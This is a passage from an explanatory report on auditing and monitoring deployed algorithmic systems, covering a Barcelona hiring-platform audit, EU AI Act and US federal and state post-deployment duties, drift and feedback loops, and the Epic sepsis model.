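| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women were at a disadvantage in the better-paid and full-time jobs. The gap was widest at ages 46 to 55, where analysts shortlisted 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men. The minimum salary for women's matches was also €1,147 lower on average, and it was lower in 15 of 20 sectors.

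Two other findings are more tentative. Non-binary candidates reached the shortlist 3.51% of the time, compared with 11.89% for men, but the data included only 285 of them. Nobody aged 55 or over appeared in the data, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. The agency's process may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the dataset.

Galdón-Clavell contrasts these results with a "model-output audit" that would have looked only at the overall hiring shares and passed the system. That comparison is a little unfair to testing. The overall shares reflect the combined work of the platform, the analysts and the employers, so they don't isolate the model. A careful evaluator could also have divided the same data by salary without auditing the organisations or people involved.

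A test of TalentClue would certainly have missed the findings about the agency that uses it. Analysts don't record the keywords they choose or their reasons for leaving people off a shortlist. The platform lets them filter candidates by sex and age, and nobody records whether they do. The agency doesn't systematically find out what happens after it sends a shortlist to the employer. TalentClue's owner gives the agency neither the matching logic nor the results of any fairness tests. If a rejected candidate asked what had gone wrong, the agency would have very little information to consult.

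These gaps also limited the audit. The data contained nothing about candidates' skills or experience, so Galdón-Clavell couldn't check whether the shortlisted men were better qualified. Nearly a quarter of the records lacked the candidate's gender. Galdón-Clavell also couldn't separate the platform's effect from the analysts', so the audit doesn't show whether the agency should change its software or retrain its staff. The audit recommends that the agency start recording search terms and monitor outcomes continuously.

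The results also depended on the year. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, with no documented retraining of the model or deliberate intervention. Shortlisting rates for everyone roughly halved over the same period, from about 18% to 9%, but that alone would have reduced the gap only to about 3.3 points. Something else probably changed too, perhaps the mix of candidates or vacancies. An auditor who visited only once would have reported a serious problem in 2017 but a minor one in 2022.

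### How much of the literature looks beyond the model

Galdón-Clavell believes the Barcelona audit is the first of its kind. The review by Davis and colleagues, who looked for AI audits of *system integration* (how a system's parts, users and surroundings work together), also suggests that such work is uncommon. As a warning, they cite the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had changed how the control software fitted into the aircraft without adequate review, and the pilots lacked training to counter its errors. Testing the software alone could not have revealed that the pilots were unprepared.

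Davis and colleagues started with 4,259 documents and kept 58. The discarded documents included duplicates and papers that weren't about auditing AI, so these figures don't show how rare such audits are. Although the 58 were selected for looking beyond the model, only 51.7% covered the setting in which people use the system, while 77.6% covered its wider social and organisational surroundings. Only four documents (6.9%) assessed oversight, which includes whether anyone has the authority to approve a deployment or decide on a fix, and this is where the council in the earlier example failed.

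About two-thirds of the documents (65.5%) also propose a way of auditing instead of applying an existing one. Some that examined a product measured less than they claimed to. One study of software for classifying melanomas described its subject as AI systems but reported only measures of the model, such as sensitivity, the share of true cases that the model detects. Davis and colleagues also cite a 2025 count from outside the 58 documents, in which Rismani and colleagues found that more than 57% of measures for responsible AI applied to the model and only 3% to the full system.

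The 58 documents met one condition of aerospace audits, testing at the level of the system, because the review only included documents that did. But most had no external, independent auditor, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Davis and colleagues conclude that these audits more closely resemble evaluations. Their searches ended in November 2024 and covered mainly academic databases, so they will have missed recent work and many audits by companies and campaign groups.

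### Good paperwork and bare numbers

Audits of an organisation should not replace tests of its model, because an auditor who checks only procedures can approve a harmful system that has good paperwork. The maker of the health-care algorithm could have defended its design well on paper. Insurers' cost data were plentiful and well measured, the programme aimed partly to reduce spending, other developers also used cost as the label, and the model excluded race. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of label reasonable. An auditor who read that defence and interviewed the developers might well have approved the system. Researchers found the harm only when they compared the algorithm's scores with patients' illnesses.

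Ragnedda and Ruiu worry about a related failure they call "bias laundering". An institution turns a political choice about what to predict into a technical target, an auditor confirms that the system meets the target, and the public hears that the system has passed an audit. They don't suggest that auditors do this on purpose, and they argue the point without measuring how often it happens. The health-care case shows how easily it could happen, since an audit of cost predictions would have found little to criticise.

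Measurement also gives an organisation a result it can check itself. Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's maker only after finishing their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on its own data from 3,695,943 patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a label that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They needed the first figure to tell whether the new label was an improvement.

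However, the 84% comes from an experiment on the company's data. When the article appeared in 2019, the two sides were still working to add the improvement to a future version of the product. The company would then have to decide whether to release it, and health systems whether to use it. To find out whether more of the sickest Black patients got a nurse's help, someone would have to check again who had enrolled, this time in the hospitals.

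## What do laws and standards require once a system is in use?

Obermeyer and colleagues could not make the company release its improved algorithm, or make a hospital check who then got a nurse's help. Laws and standards now require some organisations to take steps like these, though many of the strictest requirements are not yet in force. Most laws and standards also cover only part of the process from detecting a fault to verifying the repair.

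### Two voluntary standards

NIST, the US government's standards agency, released its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework has four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, and Manage covers much of what should happen after launch. It recommends that organisations plan how they will monitor a system, collect input from its users, let people appeal against or override its outputs, and eventually retire it. It also recommends telling affected communities about errors and incidents. A council that followed this advice would have given its benefit claimants a way to complain, which SMACTR does not provide. But the framework is voluntary, as the advocacy group Transparency Coalition notes in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The article adds that NIST is updating the framework and that state lawmakers are using it as a baseline for binding rules.

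ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, requires organisations that adopt it to carry out internal audits at planned intervals. When an audit finds a *nonconformity*, meaning a departure from the standard or from the organisation's own rules, the organisation must deal with it, look for the cause, take corrective action and review whether the action worked. Few laws on AI require this last step, which is a form of verification.

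However, an organisation meets the standard mostly by managing its AI as it has committed to. The council could satisfy its internal auditor by producing its monthly report on delayed payments on schedule, even though the report does not show the disparity between groups. The standard is also optional unless a customer requires it by contract.

### What the EU asks of deployers

As written, the EU's AI Act requires much more. Its main duties after launch apply to *high-risk* systems, a category that includes recruitment software. The EU postponed most of these duties in July 2026, shortly before the first were due to take effect.

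Article 26 of the Act, in the version the European Commission had online in May 2026, requires deployers to use the system as the provider's instructions direct and to assign oversight to people with enough competence, training and authority. They must also monitor the system and pass relevant information to the provider. If a deployer has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the *market surveillance authority*, the national regulator responsible for the product.

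If the council with the fraud tool had been in the EU and the tool had counted as high-risk, the duty to suspend could have changed what happened. The local charity's figures went to a contract manager who couldn't stop the tool. Under Article 26, the council as a whole would have had to decide whether the figures showed a risk to fundamental rights, and suspend the tool if they did. It could still have argued that a seven-week wait for people with irregular wages didn't put their fundamental rights at risk.

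The monitoring duty is limited because the deployer monitors "on the basis of the instructions for use", which the provider writes. If the instructions mention only the overall error rate, a council could comply without comparing different groups of claimants. A deployer may also lack the information it needs. Galdón-Clavell found that Barcelona Activa has no record of the candidates that TalentClue leaves out of its search results. The agency therefore can't tell whether the platform tends to leave out certain groups, and a duty to monitor the platform wouldn't by itself produce that record.

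Deployers must keep the automatic logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is short for tracing people after a slow investigation. The council's tool delayed payments to 720 eligible people over a year. If the tool had flagged them at an even rate and the council had deleted each log after six months, the council would have lost the logs for about 360 of them by the end of the year. It would then have had to search for those people in its payment records, and might not have found them.

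### What the EU asks of providers

*Article 72* requires the provider of a high-risk product to run a *post-market monitoring system* throughout the product's lifetime. The provider must actively collect and analyse performance data, some of which may come from deployers, and use them to judge whether the product still meets the Act's requirements. The company that sold the fraud tool could therefore not simply wait for complaints. The provider describes the monitoring in a plan that forms part of the product's technical documentation. The article lets the provider decide how often to measure performance and which groups to compare, as long as the monitoring is proportionate to the risks.

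The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, loosened this article slightly. The Commission had been due to impose a common template for monitoring plans, but it must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Lawmakers argued that this would let providers fit the plan to their own organisation. But two companies selling similar fraud tools may then measure different things, which would make it harder for a regulator to see which tool is worse.

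The same law made it easier to check for bias, which often requires sensitive data such as people's ethnicity or health. A new Article 4a allows deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other systems, to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias. The article expressly does not require them to look for bias. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. This protects people's privacy, but anyone who wants to check a year later whether the correction has lasted will have to collect the data again.

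Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A provider must report an incident to the authority of the country where it happened as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. A final deadline also runs from the day the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident.

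| Type of incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement of EU law, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The provider can send an incomplete report first and the rest later. It must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures. The provider must also tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause, since patching the model could destroy evidence of what went wrong.

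These rules suit sudden failures better than harms that build up slowly and show only in statistics. No single late payment at the council would have looked like a serious incident, and the fivefold disparity appears only when someone adds up a year of cases. Even then, the disparity's legal status would depend on who had irregular wages. If most were women, for example, a lawyer could argue that the tool discriminated indirectly, and the company might have to report it.

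Guidance on borderline cases has been slow to arrive. The Act gave the Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance on the reporting duty. The Commission published a draft for consultation almost eight weeks after that deadline, as announced in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

Article 20 contains the Act's main duty to repair. A provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, without waiting for a regulator's order. It must also inform its distributors and deployers. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider has to investigate the causes and tell the authorities what corrective action it has taken.

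But bringing a system into line with the Act doesn't always remove the harm. The software company could argue that its fraud tool met every requirement and that the council caused the delays by choosing the threshold. Article 20 covers only the system's future use, so it doesn't oblige the company or the council to find the people whose payments stopped or to pay them what they lost. It also doesn't require anyone to check that a correction worked, although the provider's own monitoring might reveal that it hadn't.

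The strongest provisions on follow-up apply to a smaller group of systems. Under the Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office has sole charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Office can inspect premises, demand access to a system, and order a company to comply within a set period. The company must then describe the measures it has taken. The Office can appoint independent auditors to help it monitor compliance, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on a company that ignores its order. It can also make a company's promises binding and reopen the case if the company breaks them. These powers come close to requiring a verified fix, but they include no compensation for the people affected. The council's fraud tool would remain with a national regulator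 unless the company that built it had used its own general-purpose model.

### When the EU duties start

The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, were due to come under these rules on 2 August 2026. AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, was due to follow a year later. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for the products. The European Parliament and Council said they delayed the rules because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

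Articles 20 and 26 belong to the part of the Act that the Omnibus postponed. Articles 72 and 73 are in a chapter it did not postpone, so artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* lists incident reporting as applying from 2 August 2026. However, that date has little practical effect, because both articles concern high-risk systems and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk were postponed. A provider can hardly monitor whether its product meets requirements that don't apply yet. Monitoring and reporting therefore seem likely to start in practice when the classification rules apply.

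The high-risk duties apply to a high-risk system put on the market before the relevant date only if the provider later makes significant changes to its design. The provider can keep selling new copies of the same model without becoming subject to the duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes, so a council that bought its fraud tool in 2026 could use it for about four years before the duties applied.

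The exemption also gives providers a reason not to change old designs. Suppose an audit found that a hiring tool was predicting the wrong thing, as the health-care algorithm did. Retraining it on a better label could well count as a significant change, which would bring the tool under the full high-risk rules for the first time. The provider could avoid the expense of complying with those rules by leaving the flaw in place.

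### US federal agencies

US federal agencies already have binding instructions. In April 2025, the White House budget office (OMB) replaced a Biden administration memorandum with M-25-21, Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It sets minimum practices for *high-impact* AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. It presumes that some uses are high-impact, including detecting fraud against government services and deciding who gets benefits. A federal agency with a tool like the council's would have to show why the rules didn't apply.

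Before using such a system, the agency must test it and write an impact assessment. An agency reviewer who took no part in developing the system comments on the assessment, and an official then signs to accept the risk. The signature identifies who has taken responsibility, which SMACTR leaves open.

Once the system is running, the agency has to keep testing it and have people review it periodically, where feasible. The monitoring should be able to catch changes in the system, its data or the way staff use it, and the agency must act to reduce any harm it finds. People affected by a decision should get a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". The agency must also give users and the public a way to offer feedback, where appropriate, and use that feedback in decisions about the AI. If a high-impact system doesn't meet the minimum practices, the agency must safely stop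 using it.

On paper, the memorandum's requirements cover more of the chain from monitoring to remediation than any single article of the EU Act. But the phrases "where feasible" and "when appropriate" leave agencies plenty of discretion. The memorandum also states that it creates no rights for the public, so a claimant refused a human review could complain to the agency or to Congress but would need another law to sue. The minimum practices don't apply to the intelligence agencies, and small, temporary pilots are largely exempt.

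Agencies can waive a minimum practice for a particular system if their chief AI officer explains in writing why following it would increase the overall risk or seriously impede the agency's work. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, confirm it every year and normally publish a summary. Agencies must also publish a summary when they decide that a use presumed to be high-impact isn't. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires most agencies to supply details of waivers and a yearly inventory of their AI. Outsiders can therefore see some of the exceptions, but they have no formal power to overturn them.

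Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet the minimum practices or stop using their high-impact systems. FedScoop, a government technology news site, asked 28 agencies what they had done. Some had met the requirements, including NASA, the Labor Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs. Others still had work to do, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. Some agencies had reclassified systems, which can remove the duty to monitor them even if the systems haven't changed.

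The federal personnel office, OPM, has since encouraged a narrow reading of "high-impact" in hiring. Alder (2026), in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, reports that OPM told agencies in August that AI used to evaluate applicants would usually fall outside the category, even though employment decisions are on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact. OPM reasons that if an official independently reviews the data and logic behind an AI's output before adopting it, that review justifies the decision, so the output is not its principal basis. OPM officials thought agencies had been too cautious and reminded them that high-impact systems are still allowed.

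Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, objected that an AI's summary or recommendation can weigh heavily in a hiring decision even when a person makes it. The health-care algorithm supports this concern, since doctors could override its scores but corrected little of its bias. Having a person review an AI's output may change very little, and an agency that relies on such a review to avoid the high-impact label also avoids the monitoring that could reveal how little it changes.

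The Department of Homeland Security allows broader waivers. Its new AI directive, which took effect in September 2026, lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the department's own bans on certain uses. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) quotes critics who point out that these waivers need no independent review or public notice and never expire. Waivers must still be consistent with law and government-wide policy. This should keep M-25-21's conditions in place for high-impact systems, including the yearly confirmation and the published summary, but it does not protect the department's additional rules.

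### Developers of the most capable models

A separate group of laws covers the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require these companies to report serious safety incidents to the state. California's law is in force, and New York's is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act similarly requires providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, broadly the most powerful ones, to notify the AI Office of serious incidents. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, points out that the European Commission's draft guidance on incident reports doesn't cover this duty.

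Providers can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show how they meet their duties under Article 55, including incident reporting. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council described such codes as having "limited legal effect", because following one doesn't create a legal presumption that a company has complied.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act give officials information they would otherwise lack, and several reports of the same failure could persuade a government to act. But the developer still chooses how to respond to an incident it reports. Neither law requires a particular repair after an incident or provides compensation for people harmed by it.

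Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, which requires developers of the most capable models to have an independent outside audit every year and sets rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results. A yearly audit could show whether a developer had dealt with last year's findings, which a one-off incident report can't do. The law also requires each developer to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Because the developer writes the framework, an auditor may find that it has kept its commitments even though those commitments are modest. If the developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do with their accountants, the auditor will have the conflict of interest that is usual in commissioned audits.

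Two other states, California and Virginia, have focused first on the auditors. California's AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone who isn't on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit, while SB 813 sets up working groups to write standards for auditors. Virginia's HB 797 asks a state commission to recommend a licensing scheme, which legislators may consider in early 2027. As the Transparency Coalition describes them, neither state's measures require developers to commission audits, but they might improve the audits that Illinois requires or that other states require later. New York City's Local Law 144 and the EU's Digital Services Act already require audits, but the first covers hiring tools and the second covers very large online platforms.

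### What each instrument compels

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the reporting duty in Article 55 require disclosure but don't require anyone to fix the problem. Article 73 also requires the provider to take corrective action after it reports. The largest gap is redress. M-25-21 comes closest to providing it, through appeals, and other laws give some people a right to an explanation or a review, but these help only people who know that something went wrong and have time to challenge it. None of the instruments in the table would have required the council to look for the applicants who gave up.

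| Instrument | Monitoring | Disclosure to authorities or the public | Fix | Redress | Verification | Does it bind today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework, Manage function | Advised | Advised | Advised | Appeals advised | No set check | No, voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes, if adopted | No | Yes, if adopted | No | Yes, if adopted | No, unless a contract requires it |
| EU AI Act, Article 20 (providers) | No | Yes, if the system poses a risk | Yes | No | No | No; from December 2027 or August 2028 |
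| EU AI Act, Article 26 (deployers) | Yes | Yes, of risks and serious incidents | Suspension only | No | No | No; from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 (providers) | Yes | No | No | No | In part, through continued monitoring | Formally since August 2026, but with little practical effect yet |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (providers) | No | Yes, within 2, 10 or 15 days | Yes | No | No | Formally since August 2026, but with little practical effect yet |
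| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | Yes | Yes, including most waivers | Yes, or stop using the system | Appeals, "when appropriate" | In part, through continued monitoring | Yes, for federal agencies |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (incident reports) | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes; its Code of Practice is voluntary |
| California SB 53 (incident reports) | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act (incident reports) | No | Yes | No | No | No | No; from January 2027 |
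| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly outside audit | Yes | Only what the developer's framework promises | No | Possible through the next yearly audit | Signed into law in 2026 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405, Virginia HB 797 | No | No | No | No | No | Enacted in 2026; they concern auditors |

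## How does monitoring lead to a decision to act?

The laws and standards that require monitoring mostly leave organisations to decide what to measure and how bad a result must be before someone acts. Many organisations don't know how to do this. At three workshops NIST held in 2025 for people who build, use and study AI systems, participants asked questions as basic as "If anything is found, who can act on it?" *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) combines these discussions with a review of 87 papers. It reports wide agreement that systems in use need monitoring, but few tested methods and no settled view on who should deal with the faults that monitoring uncovers. The paper focuses mainly on generative AI, though most of the problems it lists also affect older scoring tools.

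### What a monitoring plan has to settle

It helps to make most of the decisions in advance, before anyone has a bad result to explain away. Imagine a hospital with a screening tool that flags patients who may have a serious disease, so that a doctor can examine them. Each month about 500 of the patients it screens have the disease, 450 from group A and 50 from group B. The hospital's plan might look like this:

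| Step | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Measure | Share of patients with the disease whom the tool fails to flag |
| Baseline | 20% in each group |
| Outcomes | Diagnoses within three months of screening, plus a full examination of a random sample of unflagged patients |
| Groups | A and B, reported separately |
| Alarm | A miss rate three standard errors above the baseline |
| Response | The head of the clinic investigates within five working days |
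| Power to stop | The medical director, or the senior doctor on duty |
| Record | What the alarm showed, who decided what to do, and why |

The measure should be chosen to track the harm. Here, patients are harmed when the tool misses their disease, so the plan counts missed cases. Overall accuracy would be a poor choice because most patients are healthy. If 3% have the disease, a tool that never flags anyone is right 97% of the time. Workshop participants also mentioned the "streetlight effect", in which people measure whatever they already have data on, and Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people are under pressure to improve it.

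Collecting outcomes is often the hardest step. Doctors examine the patients the tool flags, so they soon discover its false alarms. The patients it misses go home, and the hospital learns about them only if they come back ill. Suppose the tool misses 100 of 500 cases, and half of those patients never return. The hospital then knows of 50 misses among 450 cases and calculates a miss rate of 11% instead of 20%. Examining a random sample of unflagged patients would correct the figure, but it costs money and puts many healthy people through tests. Rao and colleagues list late, costly and missing outcomes among the barriers to monitoring, along with records scattered across separate computer systems.

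The plan names both an investigator and someone who can stop the tool because these are often different people, as they were at the council with the fraud tool. The plan could add a hard stop threshold like the one Liu and colleagues propose. The hospital also needs a way to screen patients while the tool is off. Its written record should include decisions to do nothing, so a later auditor can ask why.

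### Drift

A tool can get worse even if nobody changes it. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) argues that every prediction model has an expiry date, usually unstated. Patients get older on average, treatments improve, and hospitals change how they measure and record data. Changes like these can make a deployed system behave differently than it did in testing, which is called *drift*.

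Some drift shows up in the incoming data. The hospital might start serving a new district, or buy laboratory equipment that gives slightly higher readings for the same blood. Staff can spot such changes within days because they don't have to wait for diagnoses, though many turn out to be harmless. Other drift affects the link between the data and the disease. A new variant of an infection might cause milder symptoms, so that patients the tool rates as low-risk are now ill. The incoming data could look much the same, and staff would find the problem only by checking outcomes.

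There is no agreed interval for checking. One workshop participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Others said they struggled to keep up with suppliers' frequent releases. Each new version may need a new baseline, because the old one describes an earlier version of the tool.

### How an overall figure can hide a failing group

Suppose the screening tool drifts and its miss rate rises only for group B, from 20% to 32%. In an average month the tool now misses 16 group B patients instead of 10. It still misses 90 patients in group A, so its overall miss rate rises only from 20% to 21.2%.

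To judge whether a rise is more than chance, the hospital compares it with the *standard error*, the typical size of random variation in the rate. With a baseline miss rate $p$ and $n$ true cases, this is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

| Data | True cases | Expected misses at baseline | Expected misses now | Standard error | Rise, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, one month | 500 | 100 | 106 | 1.8 points | 0.7 |
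| Group B, one month | 50 | 10 | 16 | 5.7 points | 2.1 |
| Group B, three months | 150 | 30 | 48 | 3.3 points | 3.7 |

The overall rise is well within normal variation, so a hospital that watched only the total would see nothing unusual. Separating the groups helps, but group B's rise passes the alarm level of three standard errors only when the hospital pools three months of data.

These are averages, and real months vary. The monthly alarm for group B goes off at 19 or more misses. With a true miss rate of 32%, that happens in about 22% of months, so there is a 47% chance of no alarm in three months. Pooling the three months lowers that chance to about 27%. But the plan allows three months for each diagnosis, so the pooled figures are complete only six months after the fault began. By then the tool has missed about 36 more group B patients than it would have at the old rate.

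A more sensitive alarm, set at two standard errors, would catch the fault sooner. It goes off at 16 misses, which happens in about 55% of months with the fault, but also in about 3% of months when nothing is wrong. A hospital watching 20 groups of this size would then get at least one false alarm in nearly half of all months, and staff might start to ignore the alarms. At three standard errors, the hospital would get at least one false alarm in about 5% of months. One compromise is to start an investigation at the lower level and decide whether to stop the tool at the higher one.

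Real groups can be even smaller. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. The study covered 198,494 visits over five and a half months at Mass General Brigham, a large US hospital group, but only 36 of the sepsis cases were among patients recorded as multiracial or of another race. With 36 cases and a baseline miss rate of 20%, the rate would have to double to 40% to rise by three standard errors. For groups this small, hospitals may do better to review each missed case or pool data with other hospitals.

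### When a system's decisions hide its errors

A tool that changes how people are treated also changes the outcomes used to judge it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital refuses ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. Its model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. Doctors withhold ECMO, and the patient dies. When engineers retrain the model on such cases, the prediction for similar patients falls to 0%. The model seems accurate throughout, and nobody learns whether ECMO would have saved some of these patients.

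A useful model can appear inaccurate because people act on its warnings. Suppose it warns that a patient's blood pressure is about to drop dangerously, and doctors give fluids and drugs in time to prevent it. The warning then looks like a false alarm in the data, so the model appears worse as doctors get better at preventing these drops.

This makes accuracy figures from a system in use hard to interpret. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) shows that a model can lead doctors to harm patients and still be good at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones. A fall in that ability can be a sign that the model is helping. A hospital that relied on accuracy alone to decide when to act could therefore switch off a model that was helping patients.

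One remedy is to hide the tool's output for some randomly chosen patients and check its predictions on them, since no alert has influenced their care. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026) notes that this is ethically difficult because patients without the tool may get worse care once doctors rely on it. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomly assigning whole units or hospitals to use the tool or go without it. They acknowledge that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the tool may be out of date. They also recommend tracking how often doctors follow a tool's advice. If doctors usually follow it and the predicted emergencies stop happening, the tool may well be working.

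### Epic's sepsis model

The best-known hospital case concerns a sepsis model from Epic Systems, the leading US supplier of electronic health records. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a new risk score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high.

Epic reported that its sepsis prediction model had an *AUC* of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system and found an AUC of 0.63. The model produced alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis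 who had not received antibiotics promptly, the patients for whom an alert could have made the most difference.

Much of the gap between the two results came from the choice of measure. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic had in effect built a model to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. He added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the two sides had defined sepsis differently. A hospital that monitored the model using Epic's definition might have seen no reason to worry.

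Epic released a revised version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the original and revised versions across 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems.

| Range across the four health systems | Original version | Revised version |
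|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis, when the threshold catches 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The revised version did better at every site, and the researchers found no sign that it worked unusually badly for patients of any particular age, sex, race or ethnicity. Most of the patients it flagged still didn't have sepsis, and the study wasn't designed to test whether the new version saved lives.

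Even this improvement is hard to measure accurately. On Epic's advice, the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count result yet, because the model's early scores are unreliable without one. At Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases. If those cases count as missed, a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of all cases. The alerts may also have influenced which patients counted as having sepsis. The researchers identified suspected infections from doctors' orders for cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to place those orders. Sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely.

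Dutta and colleagues avoided that problem by running the revised model without showing clinicians its scores. They found AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 under three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUC of 0.89, for the definition used to train the model, fell to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before a clinician ordered a lactate test, an early sign that someone suspects sepsis. They also checked the model weekly and found no drift.

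Each hospital needs its own baseline. Wong and colleagues found that the score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100 across the four health systems, so an alert level that suits one could be badly wrong for another. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the original version of the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

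Health care organisations have been slow to replace the original version. By August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the revised version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Some of them may have checked the original and found it good enough, since its AUC reached 0.84 at one of the four sites, but others may never have checked it.

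### How many hospitals check, and who can act

A 2025 study by Paige Nong and colleagues used 2023 survey data to measure how many hospitals check their predictive models. The University of Minnesota reports that the study covered 2,425 hospitals, about 65% of which used such models. Of the hospitals using models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias, according to Healthcare Dive.

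The next year's survey shows more checking. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report these results for hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024:

| What the hospital checked | All or most models | Some or a few models | Respondent didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
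| Performance after launch | 58% | 20% | 18% |

In 2023, only 44% of hospitals had checked all or most of their models for bias, and another 29% had checked some. The 56% of hospitals outside Nong's 44% therefore probably include some that checked a few models.

Even these figures probably overstate how much hospitals check their models, because only about half of the hospitals replied, and a hospital could report that it monitored a model after checking it once. Respondents were typically chief information officers, yet about a fifth didn't know whether their hospital had checked for bias. Hospitals with less money and those outside larger health systems were less likely to check. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists possible reasons suggested by Nong's team, including cost, a lack of technical skill and a belief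 that nobody requires the checks.

Much less evidence exists about what happens after a check finds a problem. In the 2024 survey, 74% of hospitals said that more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four. The most common were a dedicated committee or task force (66%) and department heads (60%). Chang and colleagues compare this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors all check the same models. Several reviewers may notice more problems, but each may also assume that another will act. The people accountable for evaluating a model also might not have the power to switch it off.

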